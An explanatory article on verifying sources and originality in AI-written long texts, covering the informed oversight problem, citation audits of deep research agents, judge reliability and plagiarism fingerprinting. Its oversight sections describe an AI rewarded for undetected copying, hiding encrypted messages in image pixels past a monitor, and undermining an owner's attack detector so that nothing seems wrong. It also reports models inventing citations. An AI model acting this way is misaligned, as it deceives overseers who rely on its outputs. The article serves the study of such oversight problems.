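# How supervisors can verify the sources and originality of long texts written by AI

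## Why a capable supervisor can still miss copying

An AI system that writes a long text, such as a research report, a literature survey or a critical essay, draws on texts it reads while writing and many more that it absorbed in training. A supervisor verifying the text has to establish that it represents its sources correctly and that the ideas it presents as its own did not come from somebody else. Teachers, editors and peer reviewers have long done this work on human authors, but AI makes it harder in two ways. A *deep research agent* (a system that searches the web in many steps and then writes a long report with citations) can produce reports faster than people can check them. Also, when the supervisor's verdicts are used to train the system, it learns the faults that the supervisor misses. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend,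 described this second problem in 2016.

Here, the *writer* is the AI system that produces the text. The *supervisor* judges the text and may be a person, another AI system, or both together. In training, the supervisor also sets the writer's reward. A *source* is any earlier text the writer drew on, whether it read that text while writing or learned it in training.

Suppose a supervisor who knows the period well asks an AI for a critical analysis of a novel, and the result is good. It rests on a discrepancy in the narrator's dates that few readers notice, the quotations are accurate, and the conclusion follows. The AI may still have reworked the argument from a little-known essay published in another language ten years earlier. The supervisor can't tell by rereading the analysis, because the text would be the same whether or not the argument was copied.

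On 6 January 2026, the New York Times published Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026) reports that a reader wrote in late March to point out similarities to a review the Guardian had run the previous August. Preston, a novelist and freelance critic with six books, told the Times that he had used an AI tool to help draft the piece and had failed to catch the Guardian material. The editors added a note linking to the Guardian's review, and the Times stopped working with him. Both an experienced writer and the editors of a large newspaper had missed the borrowed passages, which were public for more than two months before the reader wrote in.

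The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* identifies the earlier reviewer as Christobel Kent and reports that some of the sentences were nearly identical to hers. Its explanation, that the tool went online and took passages from the Guardian's page, is an inference from that similarity. Preston told TheWrap only that he had improperly used an AI editing tool on his own draft. Neither account establishes how Kent's sentences got into the tool's output.

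This copying was relatively easy to recognize. The source was a recent review of the same novel in a famous newspaper, and the wording was almost identical. An editor comparing the two reviews would have noticed within a minute, but the editors had no reason to look up the earlier one.

### What there is to check

A supervisor who doubts a text can ask several questions about it, which call for different evidence. The simplest are whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the statement it is cited for, which is called *citation support*. A supervisor can answer both by opening the source, if it is accessible. The Decoder describes a case at the news site Ars Technica, where an editor ran a story with invented quotations attributed to a developer's blog. The blog existed, and anyone who opened it would have found that the quotations were not there. The developer had unintentionally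 blocked ChatGPT from his site, and the outlet's best guess is that ChatGPT made up the quotations from the prompt and the web address.

*Citation faithfulness* means that the writer relied on the source it cites, rather than attaching the citation afterwards. This is harder to see from outside. A writer can compose a sentence from what it absorbed in training, then search for a page that agrees and cite it. The page exists and supports the sentence, so a reader who only wants to know whether the sentence is true has lost little. But a reader who wants to know where the claim came from is misled, because the writer never mentions the text that supplied it.

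The text may also contain material the writer took without acknowledgment. The analysis of the novel, for example, could have been copied in any of three ways. *Verbatim copying* reuses a source's words. *Paraphrase copying* keeps the content and changes the words, as when the writer restates somebody's essay paragraph by paragraph. *Idea copying* takes a method or an argument, and may apply it to new material in sentences that don't resemble any in the original.

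*Originality* is what a text contributes beyond earlier sources, and it is a separate matter from copying. A writer who independently arrives at an argument that somebody published in 1970 has copied nothing, but the argument is still not new. A compilation that cites all its sources can also contribute very little.

A text can also pass every citation check and still be a copy. Suppose the little-known essay quotes four letters by the novelist, and the writer copies the essay's argument and its references to the letters. The supervisor looks up the letters and finds that they exist and support what the analysis claims. The analysis doesn't cite the essay, so the supervisor has no reason to open it.

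Finding an unnamed source requires *source retrieval*, which means searching a collection for the documents from which a text was made, starting from the suspicious text alone. Researchers usually score this by *recall at k* (R@k), the share of a text's true sources that appear among the first k results. If a text drew on four documents and a search puts three of them in its first ten results, R@10 is 75 per cent. Many search systems compare passages by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. This lets a search find a match even where the words differ. A *provenance record*, which lists the sources the writer used for particular statements, would make much of the searching unnecessary if the supervisor had one and could trust it.

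### How an undetected fault becomes a rewarded one

An editor who misses a borrowed passage has published one bad review. A supervisor who misses one during training does something with longer consequences.

In training by reward, the writer produces a text, the supervisor scores it, and a training algorithm slightly changes the writer's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The algorithm receives only the score, not the reasons for it. If a reworked essay earns nine out of ten because the supervisor thought it was original, the algorithm strengthens whatever in the writer led to the reworking, just as it would strengthen the habits behind an original essay with the same score. This can happen without the writer intending to deceive anyone.

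Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same pattern in a simpler system in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their example is a program that learns video games and receives its score as reward. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about. They add that this can get worse as systems become more capable, because they get better at finding loopholes.

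Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work that agenda draws on, described the general difficulty in 2016. He called it the *informed oversight problem*, the problem of how to reward a writer correctly when it has information about its own output that the supervisor lacks. In his set-up, the writer is a system A that receives an input x, such as a request for an essay, and produces an output y, the essay. The output has a true value U(x, y), which covers everything people want from it, including originality. Nobody can measure U directly, so a supervisor B examines the request and the essay and returns an estimate, B(x, y). Training then adjusts A to make that estimate as high as possible. Christiano's example was a system that is meant to make original art but can copy existing work instead.

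Let e(x, y) = B(x, y) − U(x, y) be the supervisor's error. Training A to raise B then means training it to raise U + e, so training rewards an increase in the error as much as an equal improvement in the essay. Suppose the writer's honest essay is worth 6 out of 10 and the supervisor gives it 6. A reworked version of a fine critic's essay reads like a 9 and gets a 9, although it is worth perhaps 2 as the writer's own contribution. The supervisor's error on that essay is 7 points, and training moves the writer towards producing such essays because they get higher marks.

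A low average error gives little protection against missed copying. The supervisor may correctly judge ninety-nine in a hundred essays drawn at random from the writer's early output. But training shifts the writer towards whatever scores best, which includes the badly overrated essays that were rare at first.

### Why a cleverer supervisor looks like the answer

The natural remedy is to appoint a more capable supervisor. Taylor and colleagues observe that training a system on human approval depends on the assumption that a smarter agent, such as a human with time to deliberate, can adequately oversee a simpler one. That assumption has a respectable argument behind it, which a line of probability theory makes precise.

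Let I_A stand for everything A knows when it settles on an essay, and I_B for everything B knows when it scores one. Suppose that B knows all that A knows and possibly more, that the two reason from the same starting assumptions, and that B's score is its best estimate of the true value, E[U(x, y) | I_B]. A's own forecast of the score is then

E[B(x, y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(x, y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(x, y) | I_A].

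The last step applies the law of iterated expectations. Anyone's best guess now about what a better-informed judge will conclude is the same as their best guess about the truth. So A cannot find an essay that A expects B to overrate. B will still make mistakes, including overrating some essays, but A cannot target those mistakes, and the essay A expects to score highest is also the one A expects to be best.

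The argument requires that I_B contain I_A, and a supervisor's intelligence does not guarantee this. In the example of the reworked essay, A starts from an existing text T, changes the wording and the order of the paragraphs, perhaps replaces the examples, and outputs the result as y. A knows that y derives from T because A made it that way. B receives x and y. To discover the copying, B must have T and think of comparing it with y, out of all the texts A might have used. In practice B never makes that comparison, so A's forecast of the score for this essay exceeds A's own estimate of its value. The equation therefore fails in this case, and training can reward A for copying.

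The word "know" is used loosely here. Taylor and colleagues say a system has beliefs about a domain when it can make predictions or answer questions about it. The argument requires even less than that, only that the process that produced y depended on T, so that training can strengthen the process whether or not the writer could report on it.

Copying is even harder to detect when the AI absorbed the source in training. In a later discussion of the problem, Christiano pointed out that training gives an agent many abilities distilled from all its past data. A supervisor could study the same data, but its explicit procedure might not extract everything the agent learned from it. Giving the supervisor all of the writer's training data would therefore help but not solve the problem, because the supervisor still wouldn't know where in the data to find the copied text.

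### The plagiarised novel

Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write original novels from a collection of human ones. By many measures, it is much less intelligent than its human supervisor, but it could still plagiarise a novel in a way the supervisor might find hard to detect. It might apply a simple rewriting scheme that makes the copying difficult to find by text search, even though a person who compared the two novels side by side would easily see it. Crediting Christiano, they conclude that it is not enough for the supervisor to be more intelligent than the system, because some bad actions are easier to execute than to detect.

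The system in this thought experiment was never built, and the story depends on two assumptions that may not hold for every text and tool. The first is that the supervisor has not read the original. The New York Times case shows how ordinary that is, even among professionals. The second is that a search will not find the original once the text has been rewritten. The Times case is no evidence for this, because a search might well have found Kent's nearly identical sentences, and neither TheWrap nor The Decoder mentions that anyone ran one before publication. How much a text can be rewritten before a search misses the source has to be measured, and the answer changes as search methods improve.

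A second example, which Taylor and colleagues call somewhat less plausible, does not depend on search tools. System A generates pictures of cats, and system B must make sure that A is not smuggling messages to a third party, C. A digital picture stores each pixel's colour as a number, and changing the last binary digit makes no visible difference. In a picture with no hidden message, those last digits are random. A could encrypt a message with C's public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only C's private key can unlock, and write the result into the last digits. A properly encrypted message also looks random. B has the public key but not the private one, so it has no effective way to tell which pictures carry messages, however intelligent it is.

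In the picture example, B can examine exactly the right object and still learn nothing, whereas in the novel example B could easily recognize the copying with both books in hand, and the whole difficulty is finding the second one. Copying is therefore the more hopeful case, because any method that reveals the source also settles the question. Proposals accordingly include asking the writer to list its sources, punishing copying heavily when occasional thorough checks uncover it, reading the writer's internal computation, and giving the supervisor AI systems of its own to help.

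### Whether the example matters

Plagiarism is an everyday example of a problem in AI safety, and at least one reader asked for an example with more at stake. In an online exchange, the reader told Christiano that the motivation for informed oversight had never been clear, since it was not obvious why anyone would need an AI to create original art.

Christiano pointed to a newer essay in which an agent defends a computer system against attackers. The owner gives the agent a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack took place. The agent therefore searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, such as undermining the owner's means of detecting attacks. An agent whose job is to acquire resources could likewise convince its owner that the resources exist. In the notation above, U is the system's actual security, B is the owner's impression of it, and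 the agent's knowledge of what it did to the alarms corresponds to the writer's knowledge of T.

The reader agreed that the security case was more motivating but still did not see why it posed a problem. They asked why the supervisor could not give a low mark to any action whose rationale it cannot follow, or have the agent explain itself and use the explanation as a hint.

Christiano objected to the first suggestion, "accept only what you understand", because some actions turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a supervisor who refuses them all gives up a large part of what the agent could do. If the supervisor accepts such actions because they seem to have worked, the original problem returns, since the agent may know why the result only looked good. He also doubted that the suggestion is a usable rule, since any action has some consequences that the supervisor understands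 and others that it does not. Explanations have limits too, since a supervisor sometimes needs help seeing why an action is *bad*, and some of what an agent knows comes from complicated regularities in its training data that no hint will convey.

A supervisor who applied the reader's rule to essays would reject any text whose origins they could not establish. This would exclude the reworked essay, but also every honest essay with an unexpected idea, because nobody can prove that an idea has no earlier source. Using the rule in training would teach the writer to avoid original ideas and stick to those it can cite.

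Christiano and the reader did not fully agree. Christiano accepted that the danger arises whenever a supervisor trusts an action because similar actions went well before, even if the supervisor approves actions in advance and never scores the outcome. The reader replied that people run the same risk without AI: someone with a faulty attack detector could try several measures, find one that merely silences the detector, and keep using it. That seems right, and it suggests that the problem affects judgement under unequal information in general. Training adds a process that, in effect, searches for the supervisor's blind spots every time it raises the score.

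The objection succeeds against treating original art as a reason to worry, but it is much weaker against using copying as a model of the problem. Copying is also easier to test than the security case, because an experimenter can plant a reworked text from a known source and count how often a supervisor notices. It is much harder to set up an honest test of whether an agent has quietly misled its owner about the safety of a network.

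Christiano later remarked that by the end of 2016 he no longer thought this problem was the most serious one. But in the exchange with the reader, he still described a solution as necessary for iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI systems under supervisors whose abilities are themselves strengthened by AI.

### Informed and scalable oversight

In the same year, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a related problem, which they called scalable oversight. Taylor and colleagues carefully distinguish it from informed oversight. They describe scalable oversight as the problem of using limited human feedback efficiently when that feedback is expensive. Informed oversight deals with complex and potentially deceptive systems, a problem that can arise even when feedback is inexpensive.

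Suppose a deep research agent delivers a report with 300 citations, and a competent person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 50 hours, and training would require a great many such reports. The person can do each check, but there are too many of them, so money or automation would help. A two-page book review, by contrast, takes five minutes to read, and the supervisor has time to read it twenty times. But the twentieth reading is no more likely than the first to reveal copying unless the supervisor has meanwhile come across the review it was copied from.

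The two problems are not fully separate, and Taylor and colleagues call the informed problem only "slightly different". Spending more on supervision can buy information. When the New York Times published Preston's review, one of its many readers noticed the likeness to Kent's. No training process can show every text to that many people, but a larger and more varied set of supervisors raises the chance that one of them knows the source. In current usage, *scalable oversight* means any method for supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, which includes the informed problem. The narrower distinction is still useful for deciding what a given check needs. When a text names its sources, the supervisor knows where to look, and much of the difficulty is the labour of checking them.

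## Checking the sources that a text names

To check a text's citations, a supervisor splits the text into single statements, matches each with its cited sources, and checks whether those sources exist. The supervisor then fetches the sources, finds the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the statement. Software can now do all of this, and researchers have used it to test hundreds of thousands of links. But every step can go wrong, and some choices that seem like technical details change the final score substantially.

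### Pairing statements with sources

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe SourceCheckup, a pipeline they built to audit AI answers to medical questions. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, split each answer into statements. One sentence gave the rate of iron overload disease among people with a certain genetic mutation as 28.4 per cent for men and 1.2 per cent for women. The model split it into two statements, since a source might confirm only one of the figures. A doctor compared 330 extracted statements with the 72 original answers and found all of them in the answers, plus 6 that the model had missed.

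Matching statements to their sources is harder, because some writers put a footnote after each sentence and others put several links at the end of a paragraph. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used a program that assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the others will look badly sourced. Wu and colleagues found the intended pairs too hard to determine, so they tested every statement against every source in the same answer and passed a statement if any source backed it. With this method, a statement can pass even if its citation is attached to the wrong sentence, but a reader who follows the footnote will still reach the wrong source.

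Both methods work poorly on statements that rest on several sources. Suppose a report claims that unemployment fell faster in Spain than in Portugal and cites one source for each country. Neither source supports the comparison by itself, so a judge that checks one source at a time rejects both citations, although the writer cited correctly. Splitting the sentence doesn't help, because the comparison is a single claim.

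### Dead links and invented ones

The existence test for a web source starts with a request to its address. The server may return the page, refuse access, or return a "not found" error. That error doesn't show whether the page has disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a broken link as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none.

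They applied the test to links from 10 models and agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They also applied it to links from three models that had answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They report 53,090 links in the first set and 168,021 in the second. The counts listed for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the first total may cover all 23 systems in the collection they drew on. Across the ten systems, between 3 and 13 per cent of the links were invented, and between 5 and 18 per cent did not work, including the invented ones.

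Deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for models that run a simpler search. That difference depends heavily on Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3 per cent of the links it gave. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent, which is below the average for the simpler systems. Most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it had retrieved them, perhaps from an outdated index.

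The archive test counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never copied it. It can also count an invented address as real if the archive saved an error page or a redirect there. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but unarchived pages push the rates up, so they are better read as estimates.

Many broken links are easy to repair. The same researchers gave three models a tool that runs the link test and let them correct their own citations on 435 of the expert questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final answers did not work.

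The 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 includes only links that the tool confirmed as broken. The tool could not classify between 10 and 20 per cent of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or timed out. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If the same share of unclassified links were dead after correction, that would add about 2 per cent of GPT-5.1's links to the 0.6 per cent. The results also list as probably invented 1.8 per cent of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed, though it may have later dropped some of these.

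Invented references have already done harm. Rao and colleagues point to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone who looked up the cases would have found that they did not exist.

An invented source can have a working link. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) describe a search by Google's NotebookLM, which they had excluded from scoring for other reasons. It reported a nonexistent article with a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) that belongs to an unrelated paper. This reference would pass a link test, so the supervisor also has to compare the title and authors with those on the linked page. The researchers found no invented references in the runs they scored, which used models as recent as GPT-5.6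 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but two of the search reports gave wrong titles for real articles.

### Reaching the right passage

A checker may be unable to access a source that exists. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked two coding agents to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The agents searched first on the open web and then with a university library login. OpenAI's Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and then 79. Some obstacles were unrelated to subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests even for articles that are free to read, and one journal's older articles are online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match.

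Programs that check citations face the same barriers. Rao and colleagues describe MisCiteBench, a collection of 6,350 wrong citations that experts had validated. Automatic checking was almost perfect when the program could open the cited paper, but only 66 to 80 per cent accurate when the paper was behind a paywall. Audits also differ in how they treat sources they can't open. Onweller and colleagues count a paywalled page as a failed link, whereas Wu and colleagues test support only on pages that open. Supervisors should record "could not check" as a separate verdict, because neither a pass nor a fail would be accurate.

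Once the program has the document, it must find the cited passage. Onweller and colleagues test whether a source is on the right topic using at most 5,000 characters of its text, or two to three printed pages. A long report could fail that test if the cited point first appears on page 30.

A passage can also mislead when read alone. Suppose a paper states that a treatment halved the number of deaths, but is describing an earlier study that it later refutes. A checker that sees only that sentence will accept it because it appears in the paper word for word. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared excerpts that two open-source deep research agents had taken from web pages with the complete pages. In 3.8 per cent of the excerpts from one agent and 6.4 per cent from the other, the full page did not support the excerpt as it stood because necessary context was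 missing.

How strongly a source supports a claim also depends on context. Of the 102 weather articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools classify the articles, and the tools labelled between 40 and 79 per cent of those passing mentions as substantial discussions. A review based on such labels would overstate how much research there is, even though the articles and quotations in it were real.

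### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarize how well citations support a text. Hirsch and colleagues trace the standard way of computing the first, *citation recall*, to a 2023 paper by Tianyu Gao and colleagues. It is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources support. Let s_1 to s_n be those statements, let C_i be the set of sources cited for s_i, and let S(s_i, C_i) be 1 if the sources together support the statement and 0 if they do not. Then

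citation recall = [S(s_1, C_1) + ... + S(s_n, C_n)] / n.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that do some work:

citation precision = (citations that help to support their statement) / (all citations).

A citation helps if its source supports the statement alone, or supplies a part that the other cited sources lack. Consider a paragraph with four statements that all need a citation:

| Statement | Sources cited | Do they support it together? | Citations that help |
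|---|---|---|---|
| A, a single fact | One, which confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| B, a comparison of two countries | One for each country | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| C, a single fact | Three, of which one confirms it | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| D, a single fact | None | No | None |

Recall is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and precision is 4/6, or 67 per cent. A writer can raise recall by adding more citations, since one good source is enough to support a statement, but useless citations lower precision.

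Other scoring rules give different results for the same paragraph, so percentages from different audits are not directly comparable. If the judge considers each citation separately, as in Onweller and colleagues' audit, only two of the six citations pass, or 33 per cent. Under the SourceCheckup rule, B fails because no single source supports it, and D passes if a source cited elsewhere in the paragraph supports it. The score is 75 per cent if D passes and 50 per cent if it fails.

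### What the audits found

In the first SourceCheckup audit, five models answered 1,200 medical questions. The best, GPT-4 with web search, had a source for 69 per cent of its statements, and 54 per cent of its answers were fully supported. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the audit with seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30 per cent of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

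GPT-4's unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its answers, which contained about six statements on average. If unsupported statements had occurred at random, only about 11 per cent of six-statement answers would have been fully supported (0.694^6 ≈ 0.11), but 54 per cent of GPT-4's answers were. One reason for the concentration is that more than a fifth of the answers gave no sources at all.

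Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 newer models as deep research agents. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the statement it was cited for in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77 per cent, while the models released in 2026 scored lower, with 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48 per cent for GPT-5.4.

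One possible explanation for why a cited paper can match a claim's topic without supporting it is how agents search. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that a search by embeddings returns passages that resemble a claim. For the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y, it will return papers that mention both X and Y, including those that found no effect. An agent that cites whatever the search returned will often cite a relevant paper whose findings don't support the claim.

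More searching also seemed to make citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, more than 92 per cent of links worked and more than 92 per cent of sources were on a relevant topic. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources.

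These low scores should be read with caution. The judge, itself a language model, gave zero whenever it was uncertain, and it assessed each citation alone, so it would have rejected many correct citations like the Spain and Portugal example. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after checking only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, and they don't report how often it agreed with people. They also report 130 research questions, but the models' success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, match 25 and 29 successes out of 30. These problems can't fully explain the large drop from the topic scores to the support scores, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

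Results were much better when the tools had all the sources. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of the 102 weather articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each. A script looked for every quotation, first on the page the tool had named and then in the whole document. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 100 quotations, all word for word and on the right page. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, gave 101 accurate quotations, three of them with a wrong page number. NotebookLM, running Gemini 3.5, altered the wording in 7 of its 101. The newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the task was also easier, because the tools did not have to search the web and only had to copy a sentence.

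The same tools then each wrote a synthesis of the literature, and two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. NotebookLM used two direct quotations and got both wrong. One came from a referee's comment on a manuscript, but the tool attributed it to the published article. The experts also found errors that no citation check would catch. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the paper that first defined it describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so the literature would appear to support it.

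After checking that a source supports a claim, a supervisor can check whether it applies to the situation and is adequate for the reader. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores whether a law or case cited in a Chinese legal research report exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the point at issue. A report may correctly quote a statute that doesn't cover the situation. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly considers whether a source is adequate for the reader's circumstances, for example whether a study's patients resemble the reader.

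### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most of these audits use a language model to judge whether a source supports a statement, so their results depend on how often the model is right. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's verdicts with people's. In the first SourceCheckup study, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88 per cent. Two doctors agreed with each other on 85 per cent on average. It is easier to agree with a majority than with a single doctor, but GPT-4 also agreed with the individual doctors about as often as they agreed among themselves. It also did not seem to favour its own answers, since agreement was just as high on answers by a Claude model.

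When most citations are good, raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability, because much of the agreement may be due to chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p − q)/(1 − q). Two judges who each accept 80 per cent of citations at random will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed agreement of 88 per cent gives a κ of about 0.63. *LegalCiteTrust* reports a κ of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of models with web search, reports 0.79 to 0.88 on samples of 200 for each type of citation failure. Hirsch and colleagues asked for a finer judgement, with six possible labels for each of 50 sentences, and got 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people.

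*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an automatic judge with fifteen researchers on 80 claims from research reports. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim was fully supported in 69 per cent of cases. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. These figures imply that the judge's overall support rate was about 22 percentage points too high. Agreement rose to 75 per cent without the claims from one product, which the researchers had found confusing.

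An automatic judge's rejections therefore seem more dependable than its approvals. Doctors confirmed 105 of 110 citation failures that SourceCheckup had flagged in GPT-4's answers. A supervisor who rechecks only the flagged citations will mostly confirm the judge's rejections and will miss the bad citations it accepted.

Paying for a better model to check citations may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 claims with citations and found no statistically significant difference in how well they judged factual support. But a council of six language models supplied the answer key, so the test would not reveal errors that the models share. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single verifier's verdict as uncertain.

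Human checkers make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working alone checked claims from deep research reports. They were confident, but they were right on only 60.8 per cent of the claims for which the correct verdict was known. They did better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdict and its reasons, and stronger agents helped more. They often rejected the agent's wrong suggestions, so they were not just deferring to it. For long reports, a person will probably check more accurately by reviewing a machine's verdicts and reasons than by working alone.

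### Checking a sample

A program can test every link in a report, but a person who wants to judge support properly will usually have time only for a sample. If a report has N citations of which K are bad, and the supervisor checks n chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one bad citation is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 citations, 10 of them bad, a check of 20 gives P ≈ 0.66. So a third of the time, the supervisor sees twenty good citations and no sign of trouble. To raise the probability to 95 per cent, the supervisor would have to check 51, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

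This assumes that the supervisor recognizes every bad citation they check. If they notice only 70 per cent of them, a check of 20 citations succeeds about 52 per cent of the time.

If a supervisor checks 20 of a report's 200 citations at random and finds no bad ones, that is good evidence that the report isn't full of them. If half of the 200 were bad, a clean sample would be almost impossible. But the report could still contain a moderate number. With 26 bad citations (13 per cent), a sample of 20 would be clean about 5 per cent of the time. A random check is even less likely to catch a single serious fault. If the report's conclusion depends on one invented court case, a sample of 20 has a 10 per cent chance of including it.

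The supervisor should therefore check all the citations behind the main conclusions and draw the random sample from the rest. The sample has to span the whole report, because faults cluster and one good chapter is little evidence that the others are good. It should also include citations that an automatic judge has accepted, because its mistakes are most likely to remain among them.

### Sources missing from the list

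Recall and precision do not measure citation faithfulness or uncited borrowing. Their formulas include only the text's statements and the sources cited for them, so neither score changes if the writer copied an essay without citing it.

Recall can help a little in finding unnamed sources, because it counts statements that need a citation and have none. An uncited statistic, for example, may come from a source that the writer used and did not name. Recall doesn't help with a borrowed interpretation, such as the argument that the dates a novel's narrator gives prove he is lying, because a checker will take it for the writer's own reasoning, which needs no citation.

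Copying can even improve the scores. A scholar who has spent years on a subject will have chosen references that support each point, so a writer that copies the scholar's argument and footnotes also gets good references. To find out whether this happened, the supervisor has to search for texts that the writer did not name.

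## Searching for copied and reworded text

To find sources that a text doesn't name, a supervisor needs a collection of documents and a way to measure how closely each one resembles the suspicious text. The collection might be a library's journals, the open web or the AI's training data. The measure can be based on the same words in the same order or on similar meaning. Exact search works on enormous collections and its matches are easy to confirm, but it misses reworded passages. Search by meaning finds many of those, but it also returns texts that only share the same subject, and the supervisor has to tell them apart from the sources.

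### Fingerprints

Comparing a text word by word with millions of documents would take too long, so plagiarism checkers compare *fingerprints*, small sets of numbers that stand for a document's wording. The program removes capitalization and punctuation, then cuts each document into overlapping sequences of n words, called *n-grams*. With n = 4, the sentence "The narrator gives two dates for the same funeral" contains six n-grams, starting with "the narrator gives two" and "narrator gives two dates" and ending with "for the same funeral". A *hash function* turns each sequence into a number. Identical sequences always produce the same number, and sequences that differ by even one letter almost certainly produce different ones.

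Storing every number would make the index very large, so the program keeps only some of them. It must choose them by a fixed rule, because a random choice would pick different sequences from the source and the copy. A common rule is to slide a window along the numbers and keep the smallest one in the window at each position. Suppose the copy replaces "gives" with "offers" and the window covers three numbers. The two-digit numbers below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

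| Words in the sequence | Original ("gives") | Copy ("offers") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 61 | 46 |
| 2 to 5 | 24 | 93 |
| 3 to 6 | 87 | 12 |
| 4 to 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 to 8 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 to 9 | 18 | 18 |
| **Numbers kept** | **24, 35, 18** | **12, 18** |

When the program looks up the copy's numbers in an index of the whole collection, it finds the original through the number 18, and a comparison of the two sentences confirms that they share "two dates for the same funeral". But the synonym changed three of the six sequences. It also made the program discard an unchanged sequence, number 35, because every window that covers it now contains a smaller number.

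If the sequences are n words long and the window covers w numbers, the rule guarantees that any two documents that share a run of n + w − 1 words will keep at least one number in common. In the example, that is six words, the length of the run the two sentences share.

With n = 8, the program would have found nothing, because the nine-word sentence contains only two eight-word sequences and both include the changed verb. A smaller n catches more reworded copies but also produces more chance matches. For example, "for the same funeral" must occur in many texts unrelated to the novel.

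### Searching a model's training data

A *suffix array* finds shared runs of words of any length, so nobody has to choose n in advance. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the collection, and the program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". Sorting puts the two suffixes that start with "the" next to each other, and in a larger collection it groups all the occurrences of any phrase in the same way. To look up a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry alphabetically, discards the half that can't contain it and repeats. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps.

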